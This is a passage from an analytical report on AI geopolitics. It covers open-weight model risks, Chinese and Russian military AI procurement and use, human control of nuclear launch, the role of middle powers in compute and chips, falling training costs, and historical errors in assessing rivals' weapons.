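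Open models are also easier to scrutinize. CAISI and Irregular could test Chinese models on their own computers, without relying on the developers' cooperation. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, needs direct access to the weights. To examine the inside of a closed model, outsiders have to ask the company that sells it.

The third argument is about competition. AISI estimated that tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A commentator in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) argued that American AI companies would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious commercial threat. He is probably right about the motive, which is a reason to check the companies' warnings. But the warnings could still be true,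 because low prices help thieves as much as small businesses.

Defenders also gain from the models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems which stopped one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also cites a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack, which most hospitals lack.

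The strongest argument against open weights is that nobody can reverse a release. ARTEX, a program rather than a model, illustrates the problem. Its creator took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then people had made more than 12,000 copies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that the number of ARTEX servers rose sharply in early November.

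Clark, in *Import AI 465*, adds that most ideas about AI safety policy assume a small number of companies that can screen requests and check who their customers are. He argues that Kimi K3 undermines this assumption, though he also expects models like it to bring a boom in new businesses. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose business depends on controlled access, but his argument holds regardless, because rules about screening customers don't cover people who can use a model without being a company's customers.

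A developer could delay publishing its newest weights and still provide most of the benefits. Privacy, adaptation and much safety research would work nearly as well with a model released a few months later, though price competition would suffer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Two weeks lets a software company repair a few urgent faults but gives hospitals and offices very little time to install the repairs. A longer delay would help them only if every developer with a comparable model also waited, because one early release would give everyone the hacking ability.

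## How military AI outside the West is assessed

Any army can download an open-weight model, and the Chinese army has asked suppliers for systems that run DeepSeek's models. A country's place in the rankings of general-purpose AI models is therefore a poor guide to its military strength. An army also has to connect the software to sensors and weapons, train people to use it, and keep replacing the weapons it loses.

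The American attack on Iran in 2026 shows how much a military needs besides an AI model. According to Späth, planners used the Maven Smart System, which combined Anthropic's Claude with a Palantir data platform, to help select over 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In an earlier test, a Maven team of 20 people had worked as fast as the 2,000-person team of the 2003 Iraq war. The model evidently helped, but an army with the same software and only 500 missiles would have run out on the first day. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, which also took satellite images, aircraft, trained staff and a very large stock of munitions.

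For cheap weapons such as drones, the arithmetic is simple:

hits = weapons launched × chance that each one hits

An army with worse software can still score more hits if it launches enough drones. Suppose one army launches 3,000 drones a month with excellent software and half of them hit, while its enemy launches 10,000 with worse software and only a fifth hit. The enemy gets 2,000 hits and the first army 1,500. In its annual threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, says that armies can't keep replacing expensive weapons in a long war, and that some have made up for a lack of sophistication with numbers.

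Many military tasks don't need a frontier model. A drone that steers itself onto a tank needs a program that recognises tanks and is small enough to run on a battery-powered computer. Hacking is the main exception, since an army can use a general-purpose model for it with little modification.

### What analysts can see

Armies hide what they can do, so analysts piece together evidence from several sources.

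| Source | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | What an army wants, from whom and by when | Secret purchases are missing, and a request isn't a working product |
| Doctrine and military journals | How officers expect to fight, and what worries them | Officers may be describing the army they would like to have |
| Parades | Which programmes leaders want foreigners to notice | A vehicle may be a prototype, and nobody can see its software |
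| Exercises | Whether units can use their equipment together | Organisers can script the result |
| Patents | Research topics and who works with whom | Chinese local governments long paid people to file them |
| Battlefield wreckage | The parts inside a weapon that an army really used | Parts don't reveal how well the software worked |
| Spending estimates | The rough scale of an effort | The result depends on how analysts convert prices |
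| Intelligence assessments | Conclusions that may draw on secret sources | Readers can't check the evidence |

The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes how China's parade in September 2025 showcased unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft. Lieutenant General James Adams, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in 2026 that the parade had mixed weapons already in service with others still in development. An observer who counted every weapon on display as in service would have overestimated the army. A flypast of Soviet aircraft similarly helped create the mistaken belief in a "bomber gap" in the 1950s.

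Military spending figures are less reliable than they look. In December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reported an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the United States. A Swedish research institute put total military spending in 2025 at $954 billion for the United States and $336 billion for China. Both comparisons could be right, because the United States spends much more on running and maintaining its existing forces.

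The equipment estimate also depends on purchasing power parity, which compares what money buys in different countries. If a shell costs $1,000 in America and the equivalent of $500 in China, the method values both at $1,000 because they do the same job. That is reasonable for shells but less so for a chip that China has to buy at the world price. China doesn't publish detailed military costs, so analysts have to guess many of the prices. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) reports that other researchers think the method inflates the Chinese figure, and that Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, accused the consultancy of exaggerating the threat.

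President Trump went much further while campaigning for a larger military budget, writing that China was spending "over 4 Trillion Dollars", including subsidies. That is at least ten times the US Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate for 2025 of $325 billion to $400 billion, which also includes subsidies to arms companies.

None of these totals counts AI separately. The consultancy used satellite images of a growing aircraft factory in Chengdu as evidence that China was mass-producing its J-20 stealth fighter. Such images can't show what software the aircraft will carry or whether pilots trust it.

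### What the Chinese army is buying

The most detailed public evidence about Chinese military AI comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (invitations for companies to offer a product) that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers selected the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves.

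Many of the PLA's requests were for ways to counter American strengths, such as detecting ships and submarines or interfering with satellites. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict political crises from news and social media, make deepfakes, or recognise people by how they walk. Most had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many ideas and expects some to fail.

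The number 9,000 is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers counted anything that supports AI or autonomous technology, including virtual reality and data management, and found no requests for major weapons systems. They didn't count how many requests concerned each technique or task, because many requests were too vague. They also couldn't tell whether any of the products worked or whether the army adopted them. The documents are no longer online and the researchers don't cite them individually, so anyone checking a claim has to ask the researchers for the source.

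Contract awards are better evidence than requests, because the PLA has at least chosen a supplier. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years, which went to 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 awards with a stated price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The PLA published 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%, although the study gives it as 16%. The total value rose by 12.5%.

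The publicly announced awards total about $270 million a year, less than a tenth of 1% of the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of Chinese military spending. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), an earlier CSET study, used contracts from 2020 and estimated the PLA's spending on AI at more than $1.6 billion a year, about six times as much. Public notices leave out secret contracts, and AI built into a fighter or a missile may never appear as a separate purchase. The awards are a minimum, and nobody outside China knows how far below the true total they are.

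The contract data from McFaul and colleagues can support opposite conclusions about whether the PLA's suppliers have changed. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector, which suggests that little has changed. But of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. The traditional suppliers tend to win more contracts each, but the newcomers outnumber them. Some newcomers probably have state ties that they don't report.

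*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) uses the procurement documents to argue for tighter limits on chip sales. The PLA had asked for chips made by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. That is good evidence that it wants them, but it doesn't show how many it got or what it couldn't do without them.

### What American agencies and Chinese officers think of the PLA

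American agencies agree that the Chinese military is taking AI seriously. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) states that China was still accelerating its development of military AI. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon reported uses in unmanned systems, surveillance, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. The report covers Chinese investment in 2024, so by the end of 2026 the Pentagon's newest public evidence was about two years old.

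ODNI's assessment of March 2026 called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said it aimed to replace the United States as the world leader by 2030. That ranking doesn't show how good the PLA's systems are. The assessment's omissions aren't informative either. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the assessment leaves out disinformation, one of the uses the Pentagon had listed only three months earlier.

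The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) gives a more recent account of Chinese exercises. According to a summary by the Syrian state news agency SANA, the commission found that PLA exercises in 2026 had included AI that recognised targets and divided them among weapons, as well as crewed and uncrewed systems working together. China also showed a drone-swarm system called Atlas and a large drone, Jiutian, that can release smaller ones. The commission had earlier called for a Manhattan Project for AGI without evidence that China was racing to build it. Its claims about exercises do concern events that happened, but an exercise can't show how a swarm would cope with an enemy who jams it.

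The American assessments also give reasons to doubt the PLA's strength. Adams told Congress that Chinese leaders probably saw the PLA's capabilities for a Taiwan campaign as improving, but were unsure whether it could take the island while holding off the United States and its allies. His statement was for a hearing on the defence budget, where a strong enemy helps justify spending, so the weaknesses he reported are more credible than they would be from someone trying to play down the threat. In October 2025 the Chinese defence ministry announced the removal of nine senior officers for "serious violations of Party discipline".

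Chinese officers have long criticised their own forces in public. They use the term "peace disease" for the complacency of an army that hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), which takes its title from the term, examines whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is ready for battle. It also draws on interviews with American, Japanese, Taiwanese and other personnel who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. Most of them did not want to be named, but they had seen the PLA at work, which few people who write such studies have.

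Another Chinese phrase, the "five incapables", describes commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, has collected many examples of such criticism from Chinese military newspapers. A military's admissions of weakness go against its own interest, so they usually deserve more trust than its boasts. But the phrase is about ten years old, and editors print such criticism to make officers train harder, so they may exaggerate.

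These complaints help explain why the PLA wants AI that advises commanders. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA hopes this AI will compensate for officers whose decisions it doesn't trust. That could work for routine tasks, such as matching a target to the nearest weapon. In an unfamiliar crisis, however, an officer who can't judge the situation would also find it hard to notice that the software has misjudged it.

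Chinese specialists also have doubts about the technology. In a review for CSET of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war, Bresnick found concerns that technical problems could keep the PLA from getting the benefits its leaders expected. SANA reports the commission's finding that Chinese researchers regard a shortage of varied, real-world data as an obstacle to teaching unmanned systems to recognise what they see. Russian experience in Ukraine could supply some of that data, so China may have more to learn from Russia in this area than to teach it, even though China's general models are far better.

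### Russia: weak models, constant practice

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would become the ruler of the world. People have quoted the remark ever since as proof of Russian ambition. They less often mention that in the same talk he said a monopoly on AI would be undesirable and promised that Russia would share its technology.

Russia is not on course to lead in AI, which Vladimir Putin said would make a country the ruler of the world. Its best-known models come from the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and sanctions cut Russia off from legal supplies of advanced chips. An analyst who judged countries' military AI by their general models would rank Russia low and worry about other countries.

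That would have been a serious mistake in Ukraine. Adams said that Russia dramatically increased its production and use of unmanned systems in the year before his testimony. It also announced a separate military branch for them in 2025, which should help units pass on what they learn. Putin said in 2024 that Russia had delivered about 140,000 drones the year before and planned to make roughly ten times as many that year. Nobody outside Russia can confirm the numbers, but Ukrainians have seen the increase.

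Autonomy spread in the Ukraine war mainly because of jamming. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera, so an enemy who blocks the signal can make it miss. A drone with its own image-recognition software can keep following a target after it loses contact. Späth describes how Ukraine fitted drones with such software, and Russia had the same reason to do so. According to ODNI, each side has been countering the other's new methods within weeks. Frequent use in battle lets Russian engineers learn what works faster than Chinese engineers can from exercises.

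Battlefield wreckage shows that military AI can run on little computing power. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone called the V2U, which it said could search for and choose targets by itself. Its computer was a small Chinese product built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module that robotics companies buy for civilian machines. A country can't train a frontier model on such modules, but it can put one of them in every drone if smugglers bring in enough. The wreckage proves that the drone carried this computer, but not that it picked targets well, and Ukraine has an interest in showing that Western parts reach Russia.

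Russia's results in 2025 do not suggest that autonomy is winning it the war. By Adams's figures, Russia captured about 4,000 square kilometres that year and suffered nearly 400,000 casualties, or about 100 for each square kilometre. Ukraine has autonomous drones too, and much of the fighting still depends on artillery and infantry. Russia shows that a country with weak general models can be dangerous with AI, because it has factories, practice and a willingness to accept losses.

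### Who would decide to launch nuclear weapons

Mistakes by AI would matter most in nuclear command, the system through which leaders receive warnings of an attack and order a launch. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision. The following month the US Congress enacted a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action.

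Russia joined neither of the international statements. It also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s known as the "dead hand", which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent for automating launch decisions. Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation if a surprise attack killed the Soviet leadership. Once leaders had activated it in a crisis, it used sensors to detect nuclear explosions and checked whether it had lost contact with the high command. According to the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, and left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. This precedent for automation therefore still relied on people, although they would have had to act on very little information.

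Analysts discount these promises because no one can verify them. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but an inspector who examined launch software would not know whether the army changed it afterward. A government that intends to break the promise can also make it just as easily. By the same reasoning, Russia's silence isn't much evidence that it has automated anything. Chinese analysts should discount American promises equally, because they can read the law but can't inspect the computers.

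A government could also keep its promise and still give AI a dangerous amount of influence. The statements cover the decision to launch, but AI might detect the supposed attack, estimate its size and recommend a response. A president might then have a few minutes to agree. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. His presence helped because he had a reason to doubt the system, which an officer who had learned to trust a more sophisticated one might not have.

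A leader's motives are better evidence than his promises of whether he will automate nuclear launch. Xi has been removing generals whose loyalty he doubts, so he is unlikely to want a machine or anyone else to be able to start a nuclear war without him. But fear of a first strike creates pressure to automate. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Adams estimates that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them ready for use at shorter notice. A larger arsenal is harder to destroy in a first strike, which reduces the need for automation, but keeping it on higher alert leaves people less time to check a warning.

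### Whether this is an arms race

The war in Ukraine fits the definition of an arms race well. Each side builds weapons in response to the other's, and the cycle takes weeks. The pattern is weaker but visible between the United States and China. The PLA has responded to particular American strengths by requesting systems to find American ships and blind American satellites, and Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington respond with deception and better-protected systems.

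The main objection to the idea of an AI arms race is that AI is a general technology, like electricity, and not a weapon. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. The later Chinese contract data fit his view, though they cover only public contracts. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missiles and decide how many more it wanted, but there is no comparable measure of AI that would help a general plan a war.

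States can compete militarily over things that nobody can count. The Cold War powers, for example, spent decades trying to break each other's codes and jam each other's radar. Rendall and colleagues warn that being unable to count AI may even make war more likely. Scharre also thought that military competition in AI was dangerous, and that believing in an arms race could itself lead armies to cut their testing short.

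The term "arms race" is therefore accurate for some weapons that use AI, such as drones and the defences against them, but misleading for AI as a whole. The distinction matters for arms control because governments will find it hard to limit anything if they treat every better chatbot as a move in an arms race. Almost every improvement in software would then look like a military threat. Governments could instead try to agree on limits for drone swarms or rules for nuclear command, without first agreeing on who is ahead in AI.

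## Countries the two-sided picture leaves out

Like Russia, some other countries outside the West matter more than you would expect from their AI models. They make the chips, house the data centres or provide the money that the United States and China need. Most accounts of the AI race nonetheless treat these countries as customers of the two leaders.

### Where the two-country picture comes from

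The two-sided picture comes from counting chips and models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based largely on customs records, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself, and it is uncertain, partly because of smuggling. Researchers at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own Chinese data as a lower bound.

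Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of "notable" models that Epoch AI picks by hand, for example because they are state of the art or widely cited.

| Place | Share of AI compute since 2022 | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 50 |
| China | about 10% | 30 |
| South Korea | part of the remaining 18% | 5 |
| Canada, France, Hong Kong, United Kingdom | part of the remaining 18% | 1 each |

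The contest looks even more two-sided when measured by the compute used to train the models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up this compute using Epoch AI's list and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. South Korea's five models were probably small by comparison.

These figures are a good guide to who trains the most capable models but a poor guide to who controls or uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use a data centre from anywhere. A chip in Abu Dhabi could belong to an American company and be used by a bank in Singapore, so an analyst could reasonably credit it to any of the three countries.

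### Too little compute

The most common reason for ignoring other states is that they have too little compute to train a frontier model, and this is true of most of them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), cites Oxford researchers who found data centres suitable for advanced AI in only 32 countries. According to the World Bank, rich countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's top 500 supercomputers in June 2025.

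The Gulf states could still matter as hosts of data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists the largest that governments and companies have announced. All the world's AI data centres together could draw about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

| Country | Announced large data centres | Compared with world capacity at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 gigawatts | 17% |
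| India | 5 gigawatts | 17% |
| South Korea | 4 gigawatts | 14% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 gigawatts | 12% |
| Brazil | 2.5 gigawatts | 8% |

Most of this capacity doesn't exist yet, and some of it may never be built. The Emirati total is for a single planned campus near Abu Dhabi, which the local company G42 will build and help American companies run. The campus includes OpenAI's one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, and Epoch AI calls the planned completion date "a rough guess". World capacity is also growing fast, so five gigawatts will be a much smaller share of it when the campus is finished than it would be today. Still, Europe 2031 projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade. China has about that share now, but dozens of countries would divide the 11%.

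Companies build data centres in the Gulf partly because they can open them sooner. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places for data centres. It estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay double the American price for electricity to open a year sooner. Countries are competing for large sums, with the Carnegie Endowment putting 2026 spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology companies at $670 billion, and worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion.

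A host government controls the land, the electricity and the law. The American owners would normally decide who used the chips, but in a serious dispute the host could demand computing time for its own projects or take over the site. Washington could refuse to supply new chips, but the ones already there would keep working for years. No such plan is known, but an analyst who worries about what an authoritarian government might do with frontier AI should consider the possibility, because the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are authoritarian too. Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies puts them with China, while American chip policy increasingly treats them as partners.

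*The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2024) describes how Microsoft's partnership with G42 began ambitiously and then shrank. American officials hoped the partnership would draw the Emirates away from Chinese technology, but they also wanted to control where advanced chips went, and the two aims conflicted.

The Gulf states also matter as investors. After the war with Iran began, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail data centre construction worldwide, but could slow expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

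### Dependence on American chips

Another argument for leaving other countries out is that they run their AI on American chips, so Washington can always cut them off. This argument is strong for India or Saudi Arabia but weak for the countries that make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Stanford HAI still describes it as a single point of dependency, even though it has begun production in the United States.

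Taiwan could therefore affect the race without training any models. An invasion, a blockade or a large earthquake could interrupt everyone's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as America's. That gives Beijing a reason to avoid a war over the island, though governments have gone to war against their economic interests.

South Korea matters mostly because of its memory chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data, and two of its three leading makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean. The third, Micron, is American. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. A South Korean decision about memory exports could therefore change China's prospects more than a year of strong progress at DeepSeek. Although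 South Korea is an American ally, both Korean companies also have factories in China, so the country doesn't fit neatly into an American camp.

Japan barely appears in a count of models or AI supercomputers, but it makes machines and materials that chip factories need. In 2023 it restricted exports of 23 types of chip-making equipment. This helped make the American controls effective, because Chinese factories could otherwise have bought some of the machines from Japan.

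The boom has made these suppliers richer. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites the insurer Allianz Trade, which reported that exports grew 62% in Taiwan and 105% in South Korea in the first two months of 2026, compared with a year earlier. Washington can put a lot of pressure on both, but would struggle to replace either quickly.

### No frontier laboratory

The third argument is that no country outside the United States and China has a laboratory at the frontier. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, checked this using Californian law, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to published estimates, no developer in the 20 jurisdictions had trained such a model by 30 July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada came closest.

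Some countries outside the West train substantial models. LG's research arm in South Korea released four notable ones in 2025, as many as DeepSeek. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-180B in 2023, and Stanford HAI estimates that training it produced about 2,970 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 5,180 for GPT-4. Emissions are only a rough guide to the size of a training run, because they also depend on the chips and power supply, but Abu Dhabi could clearly pay for a large one.

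India matters more as a user. It has about 1.4 billion people, so a model that fails or helps criminals there can harm many people, whoever built it. India can also benefit from better AI without having its own frontier laboratory. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. Indian developers can also adapt open-weight models, and in 2024 the government approved a programme of about $1.25 billion that includes subsidised access to chips. It will also matter how carefully Indian developers adapt models, but this gets far less attention than the habits of Chinese developers.

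### The 72 projects of 2020

For *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which Rendall and colleagues cite, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched public sources for active AGI projects. They found 72 in 37 countries, which showed how widespread the ambition to build AGI was. Almost half were in the United States and five were in China. Six operated in both countries.

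The survey also found no large government project, which suggested that no state was then pursuing AGI aggressively for strategic advantage. The researchers searched mainly in English, so they called their total a lower bound. They were most likely to miss projects in countries such as China and Russia.

The number of projects didn't indicate how many countries were close to AGI. A handful of researchers counted as one project, as did DeepMind, and the largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Two of the four largest, both based in Lausanne, Switzerland, were attempts to simulate the brain, and neither became a contender in the present race. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not exist when the projects were counted.

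Compute has since become far more important. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If a project had kept the same chips for three years, its share of the total would have shrunk by a factor of about 36. The 72 projects are therefore a historical record of who was interested in AGI, and aren't a reliable count of today's competitors.

### Falling training costs

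Small states might still catch up with today's dangerous models, because training costs keep falling. Developers find methods that need less compute to reach the same ability, and chips get cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, each year more states and groups will be able to afford one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that soon after frontier models can help novices make biological weapons, the novices could train such models themselves, depending on how fast costs fall.

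Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how fast the compute needed for a given AI ability is falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by between three and 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and got a median of about ten, with a range from two to 400, but calls the method quite unreliable. The highest estimate in *The Closing Window* matches MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, though its author expects about 20 for the coming year. MIRI, an American institute, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, so it has a reason to stress how quickly control could be lost. MIRI's method also compares later models with earlier ones on test scores, and some of the improvement may come from distillation or from tuning models to the tests.

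The difference matters a great deal to a small state:

years to wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly fall)

Suppose a state has 1% of the compute needed to train a dangerous model today. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, the state must wait 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of ten each year, the wait is two years, and if it falls by a factor of 60, the wait is just over one year.

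Small states may have to wait longer than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. If later improvements work the same way, a country with few chips won't get their full benefit.

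The usual reply to the argument is that the leading models improve too. Pilz and colleagues separate an "access effect", in which a given ability gets cheaper, from a "performance effect", in which a given budget buys more ability. Leading developers benefit from the second, and they also keep increasing their budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1 times a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, a typical leading developer gains about twelvefold a year and a state with a fixed budget gains threefold, so the state falls further behind even though its models improve.

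This is a good reply to the fear that a small state will take the lead, but it doesn't help much against misuse. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread and suggest that leaders build defences before then, though in biotechnology even a better model may not be enough to protect against an attack.

For now, most states don't need to wait for training to become cheaper, because they can download a model. If the cost of training fell tenfold each year, the state in the example would wait two years, but AISI found open-weight models only four to seven months behind on hacking. Falling costs would matter more if developers stopped publishing their best weights, or if governments agreed to limit training. *The Closing Window* warns that inspectors enforcing such limits would have to keep lowering the amount of compute that counts as suspicious. If a single consumer chip were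 enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors could no longer police training by watching data centres.

### How these countries see the risks

The laws that governments write are some of the best evidence of what worries them. Schwab and colleagues examined how 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, handle risk assessment, model testing, prohibited uses and the reporting of accidents. Sixteen had provisions on at least three of these, but only 22% of the provisions were legally binding. No jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding rule requiring developers to have their models evaluated. These governments evidently know about the dangers, but they are trying to regulate models that foreign companies build and that they "cannot license or tax". Some are going further than richer countries. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in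 the study, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

Many of these governments worry at least as much about missing out on AI as about its risks. Schwab and colleagues note that much of their policy is about getting computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. Britain hosted the first in a series of international AI summits in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and India hosted the February 2026 summit as the AI Impact Summit. A government can think that its people face a greater danger from being shut out of a technology than from its accidents, so the change of name doesn't necessarily show indifference to risk, though a reader in Washington might take it that way.

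Researchers have also objected to a few countries setting the rules for everyone else. Schwab and colleagues cite work by Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji on how international AI governance has sidelined the priorities of the "Global Majority", a term for the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most of the world's people live. For example, eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, but none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the negotiating committee as observers a year after the text was finished.

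Other countries see an opportunity in the rivalry. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes states that want to build AI outside the contest between Washington and Beijing, at the risk of getting caught in it. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", which gain influence by delaying commitments and choosing sides issue by issue. She argues that because the United States and China can't verify each other's claims about AI, a technically capable country that both trust could test and certify models for them. Singapore, for example, might then assess the risk from American and Chinese AI instead of waiting for others to assess its own. But OpenAI and DeepSeek would have to give its testers access to their models, and the American and Chinese governments would have to allow it.

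## Why rivals are misjudged, and how a wrong belief changes a race

The US and Chinese governments have no testers they both trust, so each has to assess the other's AI itself. In the twentieth century, governments made similar assessments of their rivals' weapons, and some were wildly wrong.

| Subject | Estimate | Fact | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | In 1942 American physicists feared that Germany was ahead of them | Germany never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction | Too high |
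| Japanese air power | In February 1941 the US Navy assumed that aircraft needed 75 feet of water to drop torpedoes | In December Japanese aircraft torpedoed battleships in Pearl Harbor, in about 40 feet | Too low |
| First Soviet atomic test | In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date | The test took place on 29 August 1949 | Too low |
| Soviet bombers | In the mid-1950s some American analysts expected up to 800 heavy bombers by 1960 | The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 | Too high |
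| Soviet missiles | In 1957 the US Air Force expected hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959 | The Soviet Union had four in 1961 | Too high |

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) traces the "missile gap" partly to a bluff. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He wanted the Americans to think they were too far behind to compete, but they started building missiles as fast as they could. They had 40 by 1961, when they learned that the gap didn't exist, but they kept building and had over 1,000 by 1965.

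The fear of a German bomb has a similar history. It was reasonable at first, because German chemists had discovered fission and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail. But by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany had no bomb, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the Manhattan Project for that reason. The Americans tested their bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Both programmes continued after the mistaken estimates that had helped to start them were corrected.

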